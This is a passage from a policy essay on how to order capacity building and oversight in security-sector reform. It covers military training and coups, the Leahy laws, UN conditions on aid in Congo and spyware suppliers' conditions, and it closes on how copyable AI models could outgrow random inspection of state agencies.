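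The best-known dispute took place in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2007. It was about elections and dealt with armies and police only indirectly. In *How Democracies Emerge*, Carothers (2007) criticized postponing democracy until a country has the rule of law and a well-functioning state. He objected that this overestimates how willing and able autocrats are to build a foundation for democracy, and how much the United States can influence other countries' choices. A ruler told to build strong institutions now and hold elections later has a strong incentive to stop before the elections. Carothers preferred to introduce political competition gradually. He accepted that a country needs a minimal state that controls the use of force, but he saw the demand for a well-functioning one as a way to put democracy off indefinitely.

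In *Exchange*, Mansfield and Snyder (2007) defended sequencing. They argued that countries taking their first steps from dictatorship toward elections are especially prone to civil and international war, while those with a working bureaucracy and the beginnings of a legal system have often democratized peacefully. They warned that the wrong order can also mobilize illiberal groups strong enough to block democracy for a long time. As Carothers recounts in *The Debate on “Sequencing”* (2007), he replied that they had misdescribed his view and had not answered his main point, that authoritarian rule is at odds with building a democratic state.

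In the *Exchange* (2007), Fukuyama largely agreed with Carothers but thought he had neglected how violent the creation of nations usually is, since it has tended to involve moving borders or people. Sheri Berman, a political scientist and also a contributor, rejected the idea that any sequence is required. She argued that Western Europe's democracies grew out of false starts and failed liberalizations, which helped to discredit the old rulers.

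The institutions Mansfield and Snyder wanted before mass elections included the basis of a legal system, which is itself a check on the police. Their argument therefore does not support donors who train police or soldiers first and postpone the courts. Carothers's objection also applies to security forces, perhaps more strongly. A ruler who receives a capable army in return for a promise of oversight has even less reason to keep the promise, because the army can help him break it.

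The main argument for putting checks first is that training and equipping a force without oversight or democratic incentives is much more likely to make it corrupt and repressive. The Africa Center, a US Defense Department institution that studies African security, gives this warning and advises reformers to put "people before assets" in the early stages. It recommends promotion by merit, ethics training, protection for journalists and civil society, and decent housing and pay for ordinary soldiers. Establishing civilian control afterward can take a long time. Chile's military rulers gave way to an elected government in 1990, but civilians regained most of their oversight of the armed forces only with constitutional changes in 2005, even though Chile had more money and stronger institutions than most countries in transition.

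Introducing checks alone can also fail. *Building the Foundations and Start of Transition Processes in the Security Sector*, a brief by DCAF, a Geneva center that advises governments on security governance, recommends working on laws, policies and practical improvements at the same time. Experience in Gambia and Ethiopia after 2017 suggested that soldiers and officials lose confidence in a reform that begins with only assessments and policy papers. DCAF also says the order should depend on each country's threats, money and political will rather than follow a standard sequence.

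Doing everything at once has also failed. In 2008 and 2009 the Central African Republic drew up a plan to integrate militias, reform its forces and deal with past crimes within two or three years. The plan did not account for the full cost or for political resistance, and within three years the government had abandoned all of it, including the parts it could have carried out.

Hardly anyone defends an army without courts or a parliament without police, so the disagreement is about who will insist on the second step once the first is finished. Strengthening the forces first requires someone with the will and leverage to demand checks from a force that already has what it wanted. Donors can threaten to withhold later payments, but Sahel governments learned that donors with other priorities often do not.

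### What the reviews of the evidence found

Denney and Valters conducted the broadest of the reviews. They selected the studies on building capacity from a database of research published since 2005 on reform in low- and middle-income countries, and added one that experts recommended, for a total of 215. They graded each study for quality and relevance, and based their conclusions on the 149 of medium or high relevance.

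Most of these studies concluded that capacity building had done little to improve security. The results were better for operational capacity, meaning a force's ability to do its job, than for accountability or responsiveness to citizens. The reviewers had 39 studies on operational capacity and 23 on accountability, and none of the 23 explicitly examined whether capacity building improves accountability. They also warned that many authors did not distinguish between finding no improvement and finding no evidence of one.

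Only four of the 215 studies used experiments, and two of those tested whether police officers behave better when they are accountable to the public. In India, community members made random decoy visits to police stations, so officers did not know which visitors were checking on them. Officers recorded more cases, recorded them better and treated the public more politely. Community observers who came openly had no such effect, probably because officers behaved well only while somebody was watching. In Colombia, a program in eight cities gave police seven weeks of training and assigned them to regular neighborhood patrols. Crime fell, and officers' sense of accountability to residents rose by 4 percent, though the pilot lasted only four months.

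These trials suggest that a force can become more effective and more accountable at the same time. But both took place in functioning states, and in India senior police officers strongly backed the experiment. Neither trial tested what happens when the chief or the president needs checking.

Detzner compared whole countries. She chose ten that had moved toward a more open government after war or political upheaval and had attempted reform between 2002 and 2016. She recorded which of nine kinds of reform each country had tried and on what scale. The nine included new laws, training, community policing and independent accountability bodies. She then looked at state violence against civilians, other indicators of physical safety and how safe people felt.

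| Country | Kinds of reform on a large scale | On a smaller scale | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sierra Leone | 8 | 0 | Public security improved |
| Rwanda | 6 | 1 | Forces behaved better at first, but the gains did not last |
| Peru | 5 | 2 | Passed and carried out legal reforms after public consultation |
| Liberia | 4 | 5 | Public security improved, though local courts and prisons got too little help |
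| Burundi | 3 | 3 | The army left internal security, and the police took over political repression |
| Solomon Islands | 2 | 1 | Donors trained the official police, although others provide most public security |
| Tunisia | 1 | 4 | Less state violence, but no better protection from other threats |
| Madagascar | 1 | 3 | Legislation stalled, and voters then elected a president hostile to reform |
| Niger | 0 | 4 | Reform laws stayed in draft |
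| Nepal | 0 | 2 | Slightly less state violence |

Countries that tried many kinds of reform at scale soon after the transition were more likely to make lasting progress than those that tried only a few, even at large scale. Every country with significant progress across the outcomes had combined legal reform, training and vetting (screening a force's members and removing the unfit). Countries almost never made progress without democratization, and little of the progress came more than five years after the transition.

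Rwanda is the most instructive case in the table because it attempted almost as much as Sierra Leone, but the improvement in its forces' behavior faded. Both Rwanda and Burundi remained autocracies whose rulers wanted to keep the tools of repression. In Burundi, the legislation that took a formerly abusive army out of internal security worked well, but the repression moved to the police, which shows the risk of placing checks on only one institution.

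These results favor working on capacity and checks together. But Detzner studied ten countries and had no comparison group, so her results cannot establish that broader reform caused the progress. Donors may have attempted more where peace was already holding and governments were cooperative. She also left out countries at war, such as Afghanistan, Iraq and Somalia, and countries where she found no large reform effort. None of her ten was a long-established rich democracy, so the results offer little evidence about how fast the Pentagon or a European police force could safely take on new capabilities.

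The evidence on long-term results is also weak. Denney and Valters found no study that followed a capacity-building program over the long term, and many claims that gains would disappear when donors left were predictions. Detzner's cases allow at least five years for results to appear, but she considers reforms only in the decade after a transition, which may be too short. DCAF says positive results typically take 10 to 20 years. An undated DCAF brief lists Niger as a successful transition, but Niger's presidential guard overthrew the elected president in July 2023.

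### Does training soldiers lead to coups?

Training is the most common form of capacity building, and political scientists have tested more directly whether it makes an army dangerous to its own government. Savage and Caverley (2017), in *When human capital threatens the Capitol*, argued that training differs from other military aid because the trained officers hold the benefit. If a donor gives a government money or weapons, the president can spend what he saves on protecting himself from a coup, for instance by paying for a rival guard. He can't redirect an officer's skills, contacts and prestige in the same way. Saddam Hussein accepted large numbers of advanced weapons during his war with Iran, but refused to send soldiers abroad for training because he feared what they might do when they came home.

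They tested this on 189 countries from 1970 to 2009, measuring training mainly by the number of officers in the International Military Education and Training program (IMET), which pays for foreign officers to take US military courses that cover human rights and civilian control. Countries that had received no IMET training had a coup attempt with military backing in 2.7 percent of years, compared with 5.3 percent for countries that had received some. The gap remained when the researchers controlled for wealth, earlier coups, civil war, military spending and other factors, and when they compared similar countries. Other military aid had no significant effect, and training did not raise the risk of coups without military backing. Both results fit their explanation.

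The absolute risk is still low. In *Europe is training military forces in weak states*, Savage writes that the annual risk rises on average from 1 percent to 2 percent. If those rates held for ten years, the chance of at least one attempt would rise from about 10 percent to about 18 percent.

One objection is that Washington might train officers mostly in countries where a coup was already likely. Savage and Caverley answered that the United States often suspends the program after a coup, so the countries with the most recent coups tend to receive less training. This weakens the objection but doesn't rule it out, since some sources of instability don't appear in any dataset.

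A larger dataset then greatly narrowed the finding. *Tracking the rise of United States foreign military training* (McLauchlin, Seymour and Boulanger Martel 2022) repeated the analysis using records on 34 US training programs around the world, with more than 2.3 million trainees between 1999 and 2016. Only one program, IMET, was linked to coups (Inkstick Media 2022), and it accounts for a small share of all US training. There was no link even for the Pentagon's regional study centers, which also teach senior officers.

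Savage and Caverley's theory led them to expect a stronger effect in programs that taught less about civilian control, but the reanalysis found the opposite. IMET may select ambitious officers already picked out by their superiors as future leaders, or its prestige may help its graduates win followers. The data cannot separate these explanations. In either case, lessons on civilian control did not make the program safe.

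The content of the training may matter more than the amount. In *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization*, Scharpf and Savage (2025) analyzed 22,000 course attendances at the School of the Americas, where the US Army trained Latin American soldiers. Courses in counterinsurgency, which prepare soldiers to fight opponents inside their own country, increased the military's influence over politics, while courses in conventional warfare stabilized civilian control. The study covers one school and one region, mostly during the Cold War, but it measures political influence short of a coup, which earlier work had largely missed.

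The closest study of what soldiers take from lessons on democratic values comes from Liberia, where the United States helped rebuild the army after the civil war. *Soldiers' Dilemma* (Joyce 2022) reports a survey experiment that presented Liberian soldiers with a conflict between respecting human rights and obeying civilian authorities, both of which their trainers had taught them to do. US policymakers expect trained soldiers to put human rights first. The soldiers instead prioritized cohesion, meaning loyalty to their unit, the military and its shared goals, and this effect was strongest among those with more US training.

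South Korean soldiers faced this conflict when President Yoon ordered them to drag lawmakers out of the National Assembly. A survey cannot establish what Liberian troops would do if given such an order, and South Korea's army has a very different history. But Joyce's result suggests that relying on soldiers' values is risky when an elected leader gives an unlawful order. Joyce concludes that training can impart liberal norms but is not enough, and she urges the United States to build accountable defense institutions that can regulate soldiers' conduct. Building them takes time and requires a partner government that wants to change.

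### Sierra Leone and Mali

Advocates of reform cite Sierra Leone more often than any other case. Its civil war ended in 2002, and Britain, which had sent troops in 2000, led the rebuilding of the army and police. The order of events gives some support to building capacity first, because foreign soldiers had to secure the capital before oversight could begin. After that, Sierra Leone built capacity and checks largely side by side. An early reform created an Office of National Security, where civilians and uniformed officers coordinate policy. The government discussed legal changes with the public, and Detzner thinks this left behind citizens' groups that could press for action when officials lost interest. The police and the army held regular press briefings and open days, and set up internal departments to investigate complaints.

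The results were good by the standards of the field. Soldiers seized power in Sierra Leone in 1992, 1996 and 1997, but since the war the governing party has twice changed through elections. Denney and Valters cite studies that credit Britain's long involvement with improvements, but nobody had measured these systematically, and the army in particular still depended on foreign advisers. The danger of a coup also remained. In November 2023 gunmen attacked a barracks and a prison in Freetown in what the government called an attempted coup.

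In Mali, foreign governments focused for years on improving soldiers' ability to fight insurgents and terrorists. Captain Amadou Sanogo, who led the coup of March 2012, had studied English, intelligence and infantry tactics at US bases. Savage and Caverley write that he later taught English to other soldiers, became popular with them and wore a US Marine Corps pin to show his special preparation. The head of US Africa Command later admitted that the training had been mostly tactical and technical, with too little on values, according to The Nation's *The Pentagon Has a Small Coup Problem*.

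Donors then broadened their approach, and the United States and the European Union spent tens of millions of dollars on reforming Mali's security sector. By DCAF's account, the plans in 2018 cost 40 percent more than the available funds, and important groups in Mali had never committed to the reform. Detzner reports that the focus on counterterrorism also caused resentment, because people felt that their forces were serving foreign priorities. In August 2020 officers overthrew the government again, and their leader, Colonel Assimi Goïta, seized power a second time in May 2021.

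Seymour and McLauchlin (2020), in *Does U.S. military training incubate coups in Africa?*, urge caution about blaming the trainers for Mali's 2020 coup. Its leader, Assimi Goïta, had trained with US special forces and attended courses in Florida and Germany, but two of his colleagues had reportedly just returned from a military college in Moscow. Officers in many countries need foreign courses to advance, so most coup leaders will have taken some. The courses also prominently covered democratic norms, so Mali is a poor example of pure train-and-equip assistance. Seymour and McLauchlin stress that little is known about trained officers in countries where no coup happened.

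The two countries also differed in ways unrelated to sequencing. Sierra Leone's war was over and had destroyed most of the old security system, so few entrenched officers remained to defend it. Mali was at war throughout. Peacekeepers are a less convincing explanation for their different outcomes. RAND's *Reforming Security Sector Assistance for Africa* found that US assistance had little or no net effect on political violence after the Cold War, except alongside peacekeeping missions, where it appeared to reduce civil war, terrorism and state repression. But both countries had UN peacekeepers, Sierra Leone while it rebuilt its forces and Mali from 2013, and Mali still had coups in 2020 and 2021.

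The clearest lesson from Mali is that it matters which part of the army donors strengthen. Goïta commanded a special forces unit, the kind of unit the United States and its allies had increasingly focused their help on. Seymour and McLauchlin warn that long, intensive training of such units can create a disciplined, powerful core in a state that otherwise works badly. In Chad, foreign help for the same kind of elite troops may have protected an authoritarian government from coups.

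## Have conditions on aid, arms and spyware worked?

Donors that strengthen a security force before the bodies that oversee it need a way to insist on good conduct later, and they often attach conditions to their aid. The United States has set such conditions for individual army and police units since the 1990s, and the United Nations has set them since 2009 for armies that fight alongside its peacekeepers. Companies that sell spyware, software that secretly takes over a phone, also set conditions for the police forces and intelligence services that buy it. Spyware is the closest precedent for AI models, because state bodies use it in secret and the supplier can sometimes switch it off.

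### The Leahy laws

The Leahy laws grew out of provisions that Senator Patrick Leahy sponsored in the 1990s. One covers State Department programs and the other covers the Pentagon's. They forbid US aid to any unit of a foreign security force if officials have credible information that the unit committed a gross violation of human rights. This usually means torture, extrajudicial killing, enforced disappearance or rape by someone acting with official authority. According to *Global Human Rights* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing, "credible" is a low standard. Officials need information reliable enough to base a decision on, but they don't need proof that would secure a conviction.

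US embassy staff run the first checks before any aid arrives, and in most cases officials in Washington then check again. If the United States wants to train an individual soldier, they must vet the soldier's unit too.

An older American law, Section 502B of the Foreign Assistance Act (1974), bars security assistance to an entire country if its government engages in a consistent pattern of gross human rights violations. Chappell (2026), in *U.S. Law Requires an Israel Arms Embargo*, argues that the law requires the United States to halt all weapons deliveries to Israel, but he acknowledges that presidents have not applied it uniformly. Invoking Section 502B means publicly breaking with an ally. Under the Leahy laws, an official can refuse aid to one police station without disrupting the alliance, which is probably why officials use them routinely.

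A refused unit can become eligible again if the State Department reports to Congress that the unit's government is taking effective steps to bring the offenders to justice. Just Security, a legal publication, points out that this "remediation" exception gives foreign governments a reason to prosecute. The Pentagon's law is looser. It also allows aid for disaster relief and for humanitarian or national security emergencies. The defense secretary can waive the ban in "extraordinary circumstances" but must tell Congress within 15 days.

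U.S. officials rarely refuse security aid after vetting. In fiscal year 2024 they completed 227,571 vetting cases and rejected 96, about one in 2,400, over gross human rights violations. They suspended another 1,383 while they looked into human rights concerns, according to NepYork's *U.S. Reports Low Rejection Rate in FY 2024 Security Aid Vetting*, a summary of the State Department's annual report. A decade earlier they had vetted about 530,000 units in three years and promptly approved at least 90 percent, according to State Department figures in the Congressional Record (2014).

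A low refusal rate could mean that the rule works as a deterrent, since embassies may avoid proposing units they expect to fail and governments may keep their worst units away from American programs. It could also mean that officials know too little to identify the units they should refuse. In 2013 the congressional auditor GAO found that the responsible State Department bureau had reviewed the vetting procedures of only 43 of the 159 embassies that had vetted anyone the year before.

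Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because the government discloses so little. Keith and Uppal (2025) of Human Rights First, a US advocacy group, counted 113 units that the State Department had publicly named as barred, but former officials told them that thousands of units are ineligible. When officials disagree about a unit, they often suspend it. Suspended units don't go on the public list, and the Pentagon doesn't have to publish anything.

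Barring a unit from aid does not necessarily stop aid from reaching the people responsible for its abuses. A Salvadoran police unit carried out extrajudicial killings in 2017, and US aid reportedly continued until El Salvador disbanded the unit the next year. Several of its officers moved to a new unit that later received US support. The Leahy laws also don't cover American weapons that a government buys with its own money, because the executive branch does not count sales as "assistance".

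#### The dispute over Israel

The largest recipients get their aid in bulk, so US officials don't know which unit will receive a given rifle or shell. Since 2022 the law has therefore required the State Department to give those governments a list of barred units, and the governments to promise in writing not to pass the aid on to them. There were 22 such agreements as of September 2024, including one with Israel, according to the department's inspector general (State OIG, 2024). Keith and Uppal, citing a GAO audit, report that by February 2025 the department had barred 11 units in Ukraine, nine in Jordan, three in Egypt and none in Israel.

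Israel has its own vetting process under the Leahy law, which bars US aid to foreign security units that commit gross human rights violations. For other countries, specialists on the law usually make the decision, and one official's objection can be enough to stop the aid. For Israel, according to Truthout, a panel has to reach consensus, and only the deputy secretary of state can declare a unit ineligible. In April 2024 the State Department found that five Israeli units had committed gross violations. It accepted that four had already made amends, and it kept the fifth eligible during talks with Israel before clearing it too.

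The department's inspector general examined this system in a report completed in September 2025, which stayed classified for about a year. McBrien (2026), in *Newly Public IG Report Sheds Light on Biden Administration Arms Transfers*, reported a backlog of more than 12 years in reviewing allegations against Israeli units. The inspector general also found that the department had not given its staff complete guidance on aid it cannot trace. Almost half of US posts abroad had not answered an annual question about whether their host country received such aid, according to *Aiuti militari Usa a Israele*, an account in the partisan Italian outlet L'Antidiplomatico.

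Charles Blaha, who worked on this vetting at the State Department until 2023, argued in November that the delay amounts to an unlawful exemption (*Inspector General Report Shows State Department's Unlawful "Israel Exception"*, 2026). He says Secretary of State Antony Blinken declined to apply the law for fear of disrupting ceasefire talks. Blaha now advises a group that has supported a lawsuit over the policy, so he is not neutral, but the backlog figure comes from the government's inspector general.

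The department has said its reviews are still under way. Its defenders can also point out that Israel has working courts and military prosecutors, and that the law lets aid continue when a government punishes offenders. These points would justify clearing a unit after reviewing its case, but not leaving cases undecided for 12 years.

In November 2025, eleven senators asked for faster decisions in a letter published by the Office of Senator Van Hollen (2025). They quoted the *Washington Post*'s finding that the inspector general had counted "many hundreds" of potential violations in Gaza. In August 2026, a Democratic National Committee panel backed enforcing the laws "in every region of the world, without exception", according to the Orlando Advocate's *Progressives Win Pair of Victories at DNC Meeting*. From January, Democrats will control the committees that can call officials to explain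 the backlog.

Overseers may find that officials have less evidence to show them. An adviser to the US ambassador in Jerusalem suppressed embassy reports on Israeli violence and insisted on seeing all communications from the section that covers Palestinian affairs, according to The New Republic's *Trump Official Hides Damning Report on Israel Killing Americans*, which cites *The New York Times*. Cables fell from several a week to a few a month. Leahy vetting begins with what embassies know, so an official who doesn't want a unit barred can keep the evidence from reaching Washington. The Pentagon has also had trouble tracking equipment. Its inspector general concluded in December 2025 that the military had improperly tracked more than $13 billion in aid to Israel (Noury, 2025).

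### The United Nations in Congo

In 2009 UN peacekeepers in eastern Congo supplied the national army with food, fuel and transport for an offensive against Rwandan Hutu rebels. That November the mission stopped supporting one brigade, the 213th, after finding that its soldiers had killed at least 62 civilians. In 2011 the Secretary-General turned this practice into a rule for the whole organization, the human rights due diligence policy.

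Before any part of the UN helps an army or police force, it must assess the risk that the recipients will commit grave violations. It must refuse if the risk is real and the authorities won't reduce it. If the recipients commit violations later, it must raise them with the authorities and suspend support if the violations continue. In Congo, the UN mission's own human rights staff do much of the checking. They can travel to the scene and interview victims, so they depend less on what a government or an ambassador chooses to report. The UN publishes no regular worldwide count of refusals, so a refusal rate like the American one can't be calculated.

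A UN threat to withdraw support from Congolese army units brought some results in 2013. In November 2012, Congolese soldiers retreating from rebels had raped more than 130 women and girls in and around the town of Minova. UN investigators identified the battalions, and the UN mission warned that it would stop supporting two of them unless the government acted. One was the 391st, which US special forces had trained in 2010. The government suspended 12 officers and put soldiers on trial, and the UN continued its support. In May 2014 the court convicted only two of the 39 defendants of rape. The UN got the action against suspects that it had asked for, but it had no similar influence over the quality of the investigation or the trial.

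The better-known case came in January 2015, when Congo was about to attack the same Hutu rebels, by then known as the FDLR, and the UN had promised to help. The government put General Bruno Mandevu in charge of the operation and General Fall Sikabwe in command of the military region. The UN suspected both men of serious abuses and linked Mandevu to more than 100 violations. It asked for new commanders and withheld its support when the government refused. President Joseph Kabila's government then said it would act without the UN, and its troops began the operation in late February.

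The UN's demand was very narrow and rested on its own evidence. But the operation mattered to the UN at least as much as to Kabila, because foreign governments had been pressing for action against the FDLR for years. Kabila could also fight without the mission's fuel and rations, though less well, and publicly giving way on the choice of generals would have weakened his authority over his army. Cooperation resumed under an agreement in January 2016. UN experts found that the offensive had scattered the rebels but had not destroyed them.

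The refusal kept UN supplies out of an operation whose commander the UN suspected of atrocities. It is harder to know whether the refusal made civilians safer. A mission that helps plan an offensive can object to a target or report what it sees, and the UN gave up the chance to do either by refusing to take part.

### Spyware

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, spyware that can read a phone's messages and turn on its microphone and camera. Israel's defense ministry must license each export. NSO's contracts limit customers to investigating serious crime and terrorism, and a company committee reviews prospective buyers. In a June 2021 transparency report, NSO said it had 60 customers in 40 countries, had turned down more than $300 million in sales over human rights, and had disconnected five customers for misuse since 2016. Court documents unsealed in the United States in 2024 put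 the number of disconnected customers at ten.

Less than three weeks after that report, journalists from 17 news organizations published the Pegasus Project with Amnesty International. They had a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had selected as belonging to people of interest. The owners included journalists, lawyers, activists and politicians. Amnesty examined 67 of the phones and found traces of infection or attempted infection on 37. NSO denied that the list had anything to do with its customers' targets, and a number on a list doesn't prove that anyone hacked the phone. The forensic traces are much stronger evidence that customers were using Pegasus on people who were neither criminals nor terrorists.

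NSO could have done more than it did to check how customers used its Pegasus spyware. Its contracts let it demand a customer's logs when it investigates a complaint, and it can shut down a system remotely, though it has said that it does not operate Pegasus for its customers or see whom they target. WhatsApp, which sued the company over the hacking of about 1,400 users in 2019, cited testimony that a customer only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest. Yet NSO relied on complaints to learn of misuse, and people whose phones Pegasus has infected rarely complain because they usually don't know about it.

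In August 2020 NSO learned that its Pegasus software might have been used against Princess Haya, the former wife of Dubai's ruler, and her British lawyers during a custody case in London. The company warned the lawyers through Cherie Blair, who was advising it. A researcher at Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates spyware, independently found signs of the hacking. An English court later found that the ruler's agents were responsible. NSO ended the contract and said it had changed Pegasus so that customers could no longer target British numbers. A technical block like this is easier to enforce than a ban on misuse, but it protects only people with British numbers.

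The Saudi case shows how a cut-off can fail. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that NSO cancelled its Saudi contract after Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, then resumed business in 2019 with the Israeli government's encouragement. Governments can use the exports they license to improve relations with other countries, so the Israeli government, which should have been a second check on NSO's sales, may have pushed the company to drop its own.

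Pressure on the supplier had a clearer effect. In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO on a blacklist that limits its access to American technology. Israel then reportedly cut the number of countries to which its companies could sell hacking tools from 102 to 37. NSO's lenders worried that it would default. But governments could still buy spyware from NSO's competitors.

#### Paragon and Italy

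One competitor, Paragon, another Israeli company, sold spyware called Graphite and advertised itself as the responsible alternative. On January 31, 2025, WhatsApp announced that someone had used Graphite to target about 90 people. They included Francesco Cancellato, the editor of the Italian news site Fanpage, and activists who rescue migrants at sea. Within a week the press reported that Paragon had ended its contracts with Italy.

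Copasir, the parliamentary committee that oversees Italy's secret services, reported in June that the domestic and foreign intelligence services had both used Graphite and had lawfully monitored some of the activists. It found no evidence that either service had targeted Cancellato. A week later, Citizen Lab reported finding traces of Graphite on the phone of another Fanpage journalist, Ciro Pellegrino. The committee's inquiry did not establish who had hacked the journalists.

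Paragon and the government disagree about why the contracts ended. Paragon said it left after the authorities declined its offer of a way to check whether anyone had used the system against Cancellato. The government said the two sides agreed to end the contracts, and that letting a foreign company inspect intelligence records would have endangered security. That concern is reasonable, and most intelligence services would share it.

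Paragon could not inspect the logs of each operation because they were on the customer's servers. The parliamentary committee visited the agencies to examine them. This has one advantage over inspection by the supplier, which is that the people reading the logs answer to voters. But the committee could examine only the systems that the services showed it, and outside researchers still found an infection it could not explain. When Microsoft investigated the Israeli military's use of its cloud, it owned the servers but had promised not to read what was on them.

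Italy could do without Paragon because it has its own spyware makers and other countries' companies would also sell to it. Paragon also had less to lose than it might seem, since by August 2025 US immigration authorities had lifted a stop-work order on their $2 million contract with the company.

In most of these cases, outsiders raised the first alarm. WhatsApp and Citizen Lab did so over Graphite. In December 2024, Amnesty reported that Serbian authorities had got into the phones of journalists and activists using tools from Cellebrite, an Israeli firm whose products extract data from seized phones. Two months later, Cellebrite stopped the customers concerned from using its products. Leaked emails from the Italian firm Hacking Team showed that it suspended service to Ethiopia after evidence that its spyware had targeted journalists, but then negotiated to keep the account.

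### What the statistics show

Researchers have not isolated the effect of the Leahy laws or of the UN policy. To do that, they would need to find similar units that officials had treated differently. They know more about what happens when military aid rises.

The most careful study is Dube and Naidu's *Bases, Bullets, and Ballots* (2015), on Colombia, one of the largest recipients of US military aid at the time. It compares violence in municipalities with and without an army base as American aid rose and fell between 1988 and 2005, because aid that strengthens the army should have its greatest effects near the bases. A 1 percent increase in aid raised paramilitary attacks by about 1.5 percent more in municipalities with a base than in those without. The paramilitaries were illegal private armies that often worked with soldiers. Aid had no significant effect on attacks by the guerrillas the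 army was meant to defeat. Voter turnout also fell where politics was contested.

Washington might have sent more aid because violence near the bases was getting worse. To account for this possibility, Dube and Naidu used changes in US military aid to countries outside Latin America, which follow American budgets and wars elsewhere and should be unrelated to events in any particular Colombian town. The result held, but it comes from one country, where collusion between soldiers and paramilitaries was unusually common.

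The Leahy laws were already in force for the last years of that period, and Colombia shows how conditions on aid to individual military units can miss harm done through other groups. Officials vetting a brigade look for abuses by that brigade, so its record may stay clean if its soldiers pass weapons or information to a paramilitary group that does the killing. Conditions on AI access could miss harm in the same way if a state body with a model passes the results to a militia or to another agency that could not get the model itself.

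Work on more countries points the same way. *Arming the Peace* (Sullivan, Blanken and Rice, 2020) studied states emerging from civil wars between 1956 and 2012 and found more repression where foreign powers had given more military aid and arms. The aid was not assigned at random, so the pattern may reflect donors sending weapons to governments already inclined to use them on their citizens.

Studies of conditions on civilian aid and trade are more encouraging. The presidency of the Council of the European Union rotates among member states on a fixed schedule. Carnegie and Marinov (2017) found that former colonies receive more aid, whatever their own behavior, when their former colonizer holds the presidency as the EU prepares its budget. The extra aid improved human rights and democracy for a few years, which Carnegie and Marinov attribute to the EU's ability to demand reforms in return.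 Donno and Neureiter (2018) found that human rights clauses in EU agreements were associated with less repression mainly in countries that depended heavily on EU aid.

This is only indirect evidence about arms and spyware, since a development budget is easier to withhold than help against an armed enemy. Nielsen (2013) also found that donors tend to cut aid to repressive governments when political ties are weak or the abuses have become widely known, which fits the difference between the cases of the Caribbean police station and the Israeli battalion fairly well.

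### When a condition changed behavior

The table compares five cases in which a grantor had evidence of abuse and had to decide whether to act.

| Case | What the grantor asked for | Who found the evidence | What the recipient could do without the grantor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congolese battalions, 2013 | Action against suspects in two units | UN investigators | Fight without UN supplies | Officers suspended, few rape convictions |
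| Congolese generals, 2015 | Two new commanders | UN staff | Fight without UN supplies, and did | Generals kept, UN support withheld |
| Israeli units | Justice for abuses, or no US aid to the unit | Journalists, rights groups and US officials | Draw on its own budget and arms industry | No unit barred as of February 2025 |
| Dubai, 2020 | Use of Pegasus only against crime and terrorism | NSO and Citizen Lab | Buy from a competitor | Contract ended |
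| Italy, 2025 | A check on whether Graphite had hit a journalist | WhatsApp and Citizen Lab | Buy from a competitor | Contracts ended, no culprit found |

A narrow demand helped the two Congo missions act at all, because everybody could see whether the government had met it. The two cases also had the same source of information and the same grantor, but they differed in how much the government had to give up to comply. Suspending officers and trying soldiers required little of the government, which may not have cared much how the trials ended. Replacing the generals would have meant accepting a foreign veto over command during a war, which is close to what the Pentagon said it could not accept from Anthropic in 2026.

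The grantor's willingness to give something up explains more of the Israeli case than any flaw in the law. The State Department had a workable rule and many allegations, but it created a procedure that rarely had to reach a decision. NSO and Paragon could bear losing the revenue from one customer, and Paragon kept its American business. Losing a whole market would have tested their principles more.

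Ending access doesn't necessarily change conduct. A supplier that switches off its software stops the abuse that depends on it, even if the customer is unwilling to change. The UN could withhold fuel from the Congolese army but could not withdraw the army itself. The effect of cutting off spyware may likewise last only until the agency finds another supplier, and neither Dubai nor Italy had to reform its services to look for one.

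Two cases don't fit this pattern. Between 2002 and 2008, Colombian soldiers killed at least 6,402 civilians and passed them off as guerrillas killed in combat, according to the country's special peace court. The United States never seriously threatened to end the alliance, and the $55 million or so in military aid that Leahy held up in 2007 was a small part of the total. Yet the killings fell steeply after October 2008, when families and journalists identified young men from Soacha, a poor suburb of Bogotá, among the dead, and the government dismissed 27 officers and soldiers. The freeze may have added to the pressure, but the scandal at home probably mattered more.

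In Bangladesh, an aid cut-off that met most of the requirements seems to have achieved little. In 2018 the United States publicly imposed a narrow ban on aid to the Rapid Action Battalion, a police unit notorious for extrajudicial killings. That year security forces killed more than 400 people in a campaign against drugs, according to the Bangladeshi rights group Ain o Salish Kendra. In December 2021 Washington imposed financial sanctions on the battalion and several of its current and former commanders, and Ain o Salish Kendra counted about 20 such killings in 2022. Losing access to banks and foreign travel may have mattered more to officers than losing American training. But the count had already dropped sharply before the sanctions, after police shot dead a retired army major in July 2020 and outraged the army, so the sanctions can explain only part of the fall.

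## What changes when the capability can be copied?

When the UN withheld its support from the Congolese army in 2015, the fuel and rations stayed in UN depots. A model's weights are a file, so an agency can copy them, which it can't do with fuel, soldiers or trucks. It can load one set of weights onto more chips and run thousands of copies at once. It can also send the file to another computer, whose owner then has the whole model while the agency still has it too.

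### Capacity without recruits

A government must train every officer it adds to a police force, but an AI model has to be developed only once. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding model weights from thieves, puts the marginal cost of reusing a finished model at almost nothing.

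Each running copy still needs chips and electricity, but these cost little compared with a salary. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on a simulated break-in to a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that one long attempt cost roughly $85 with a leading American model and $46 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, although GLM-5.2 usually stalled about a third of the way through. A second attempt costs about the same as the first and doesn't require hiring another expert.

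The number of chips therefore sets the size of the workforce. Forethought estimated an upper limit for 2030 by dividing the computing power that the largest AI company might then have, about 10²³ operations a second, by estimates of what a human brain uses, which range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If models were as efficient as brains, the company could run between a million and ten billion copies. This range is too wide to be a forecast, but even a million copies would be about as many as the soldiers in a very large army.

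The number of inspectors doesn't grow as fast as the number of model copies. In a hypothetical example, an agency has 100 analysts who review 5,000 files a day, and inspectors check 50 of those files at random. The agency then replaces the analysts with 10,000 model copies that review 5 million files a day, while inspectors still check 50. In both cases, 50 of the day's files are improper because an official has used the system to target personal enemies.

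| | 100 analysts | 10,000 model copies |
|---|---|---|
| Files reviewed each day | 5,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Files inspected each day | 50 | 50 |
| Share inspected | 1% | 0.001% |
| Chance that a day's inspection includes an improper file | About 40% | About 0.05% |
| Average wait until it does | Two to three days | About five and a half years |

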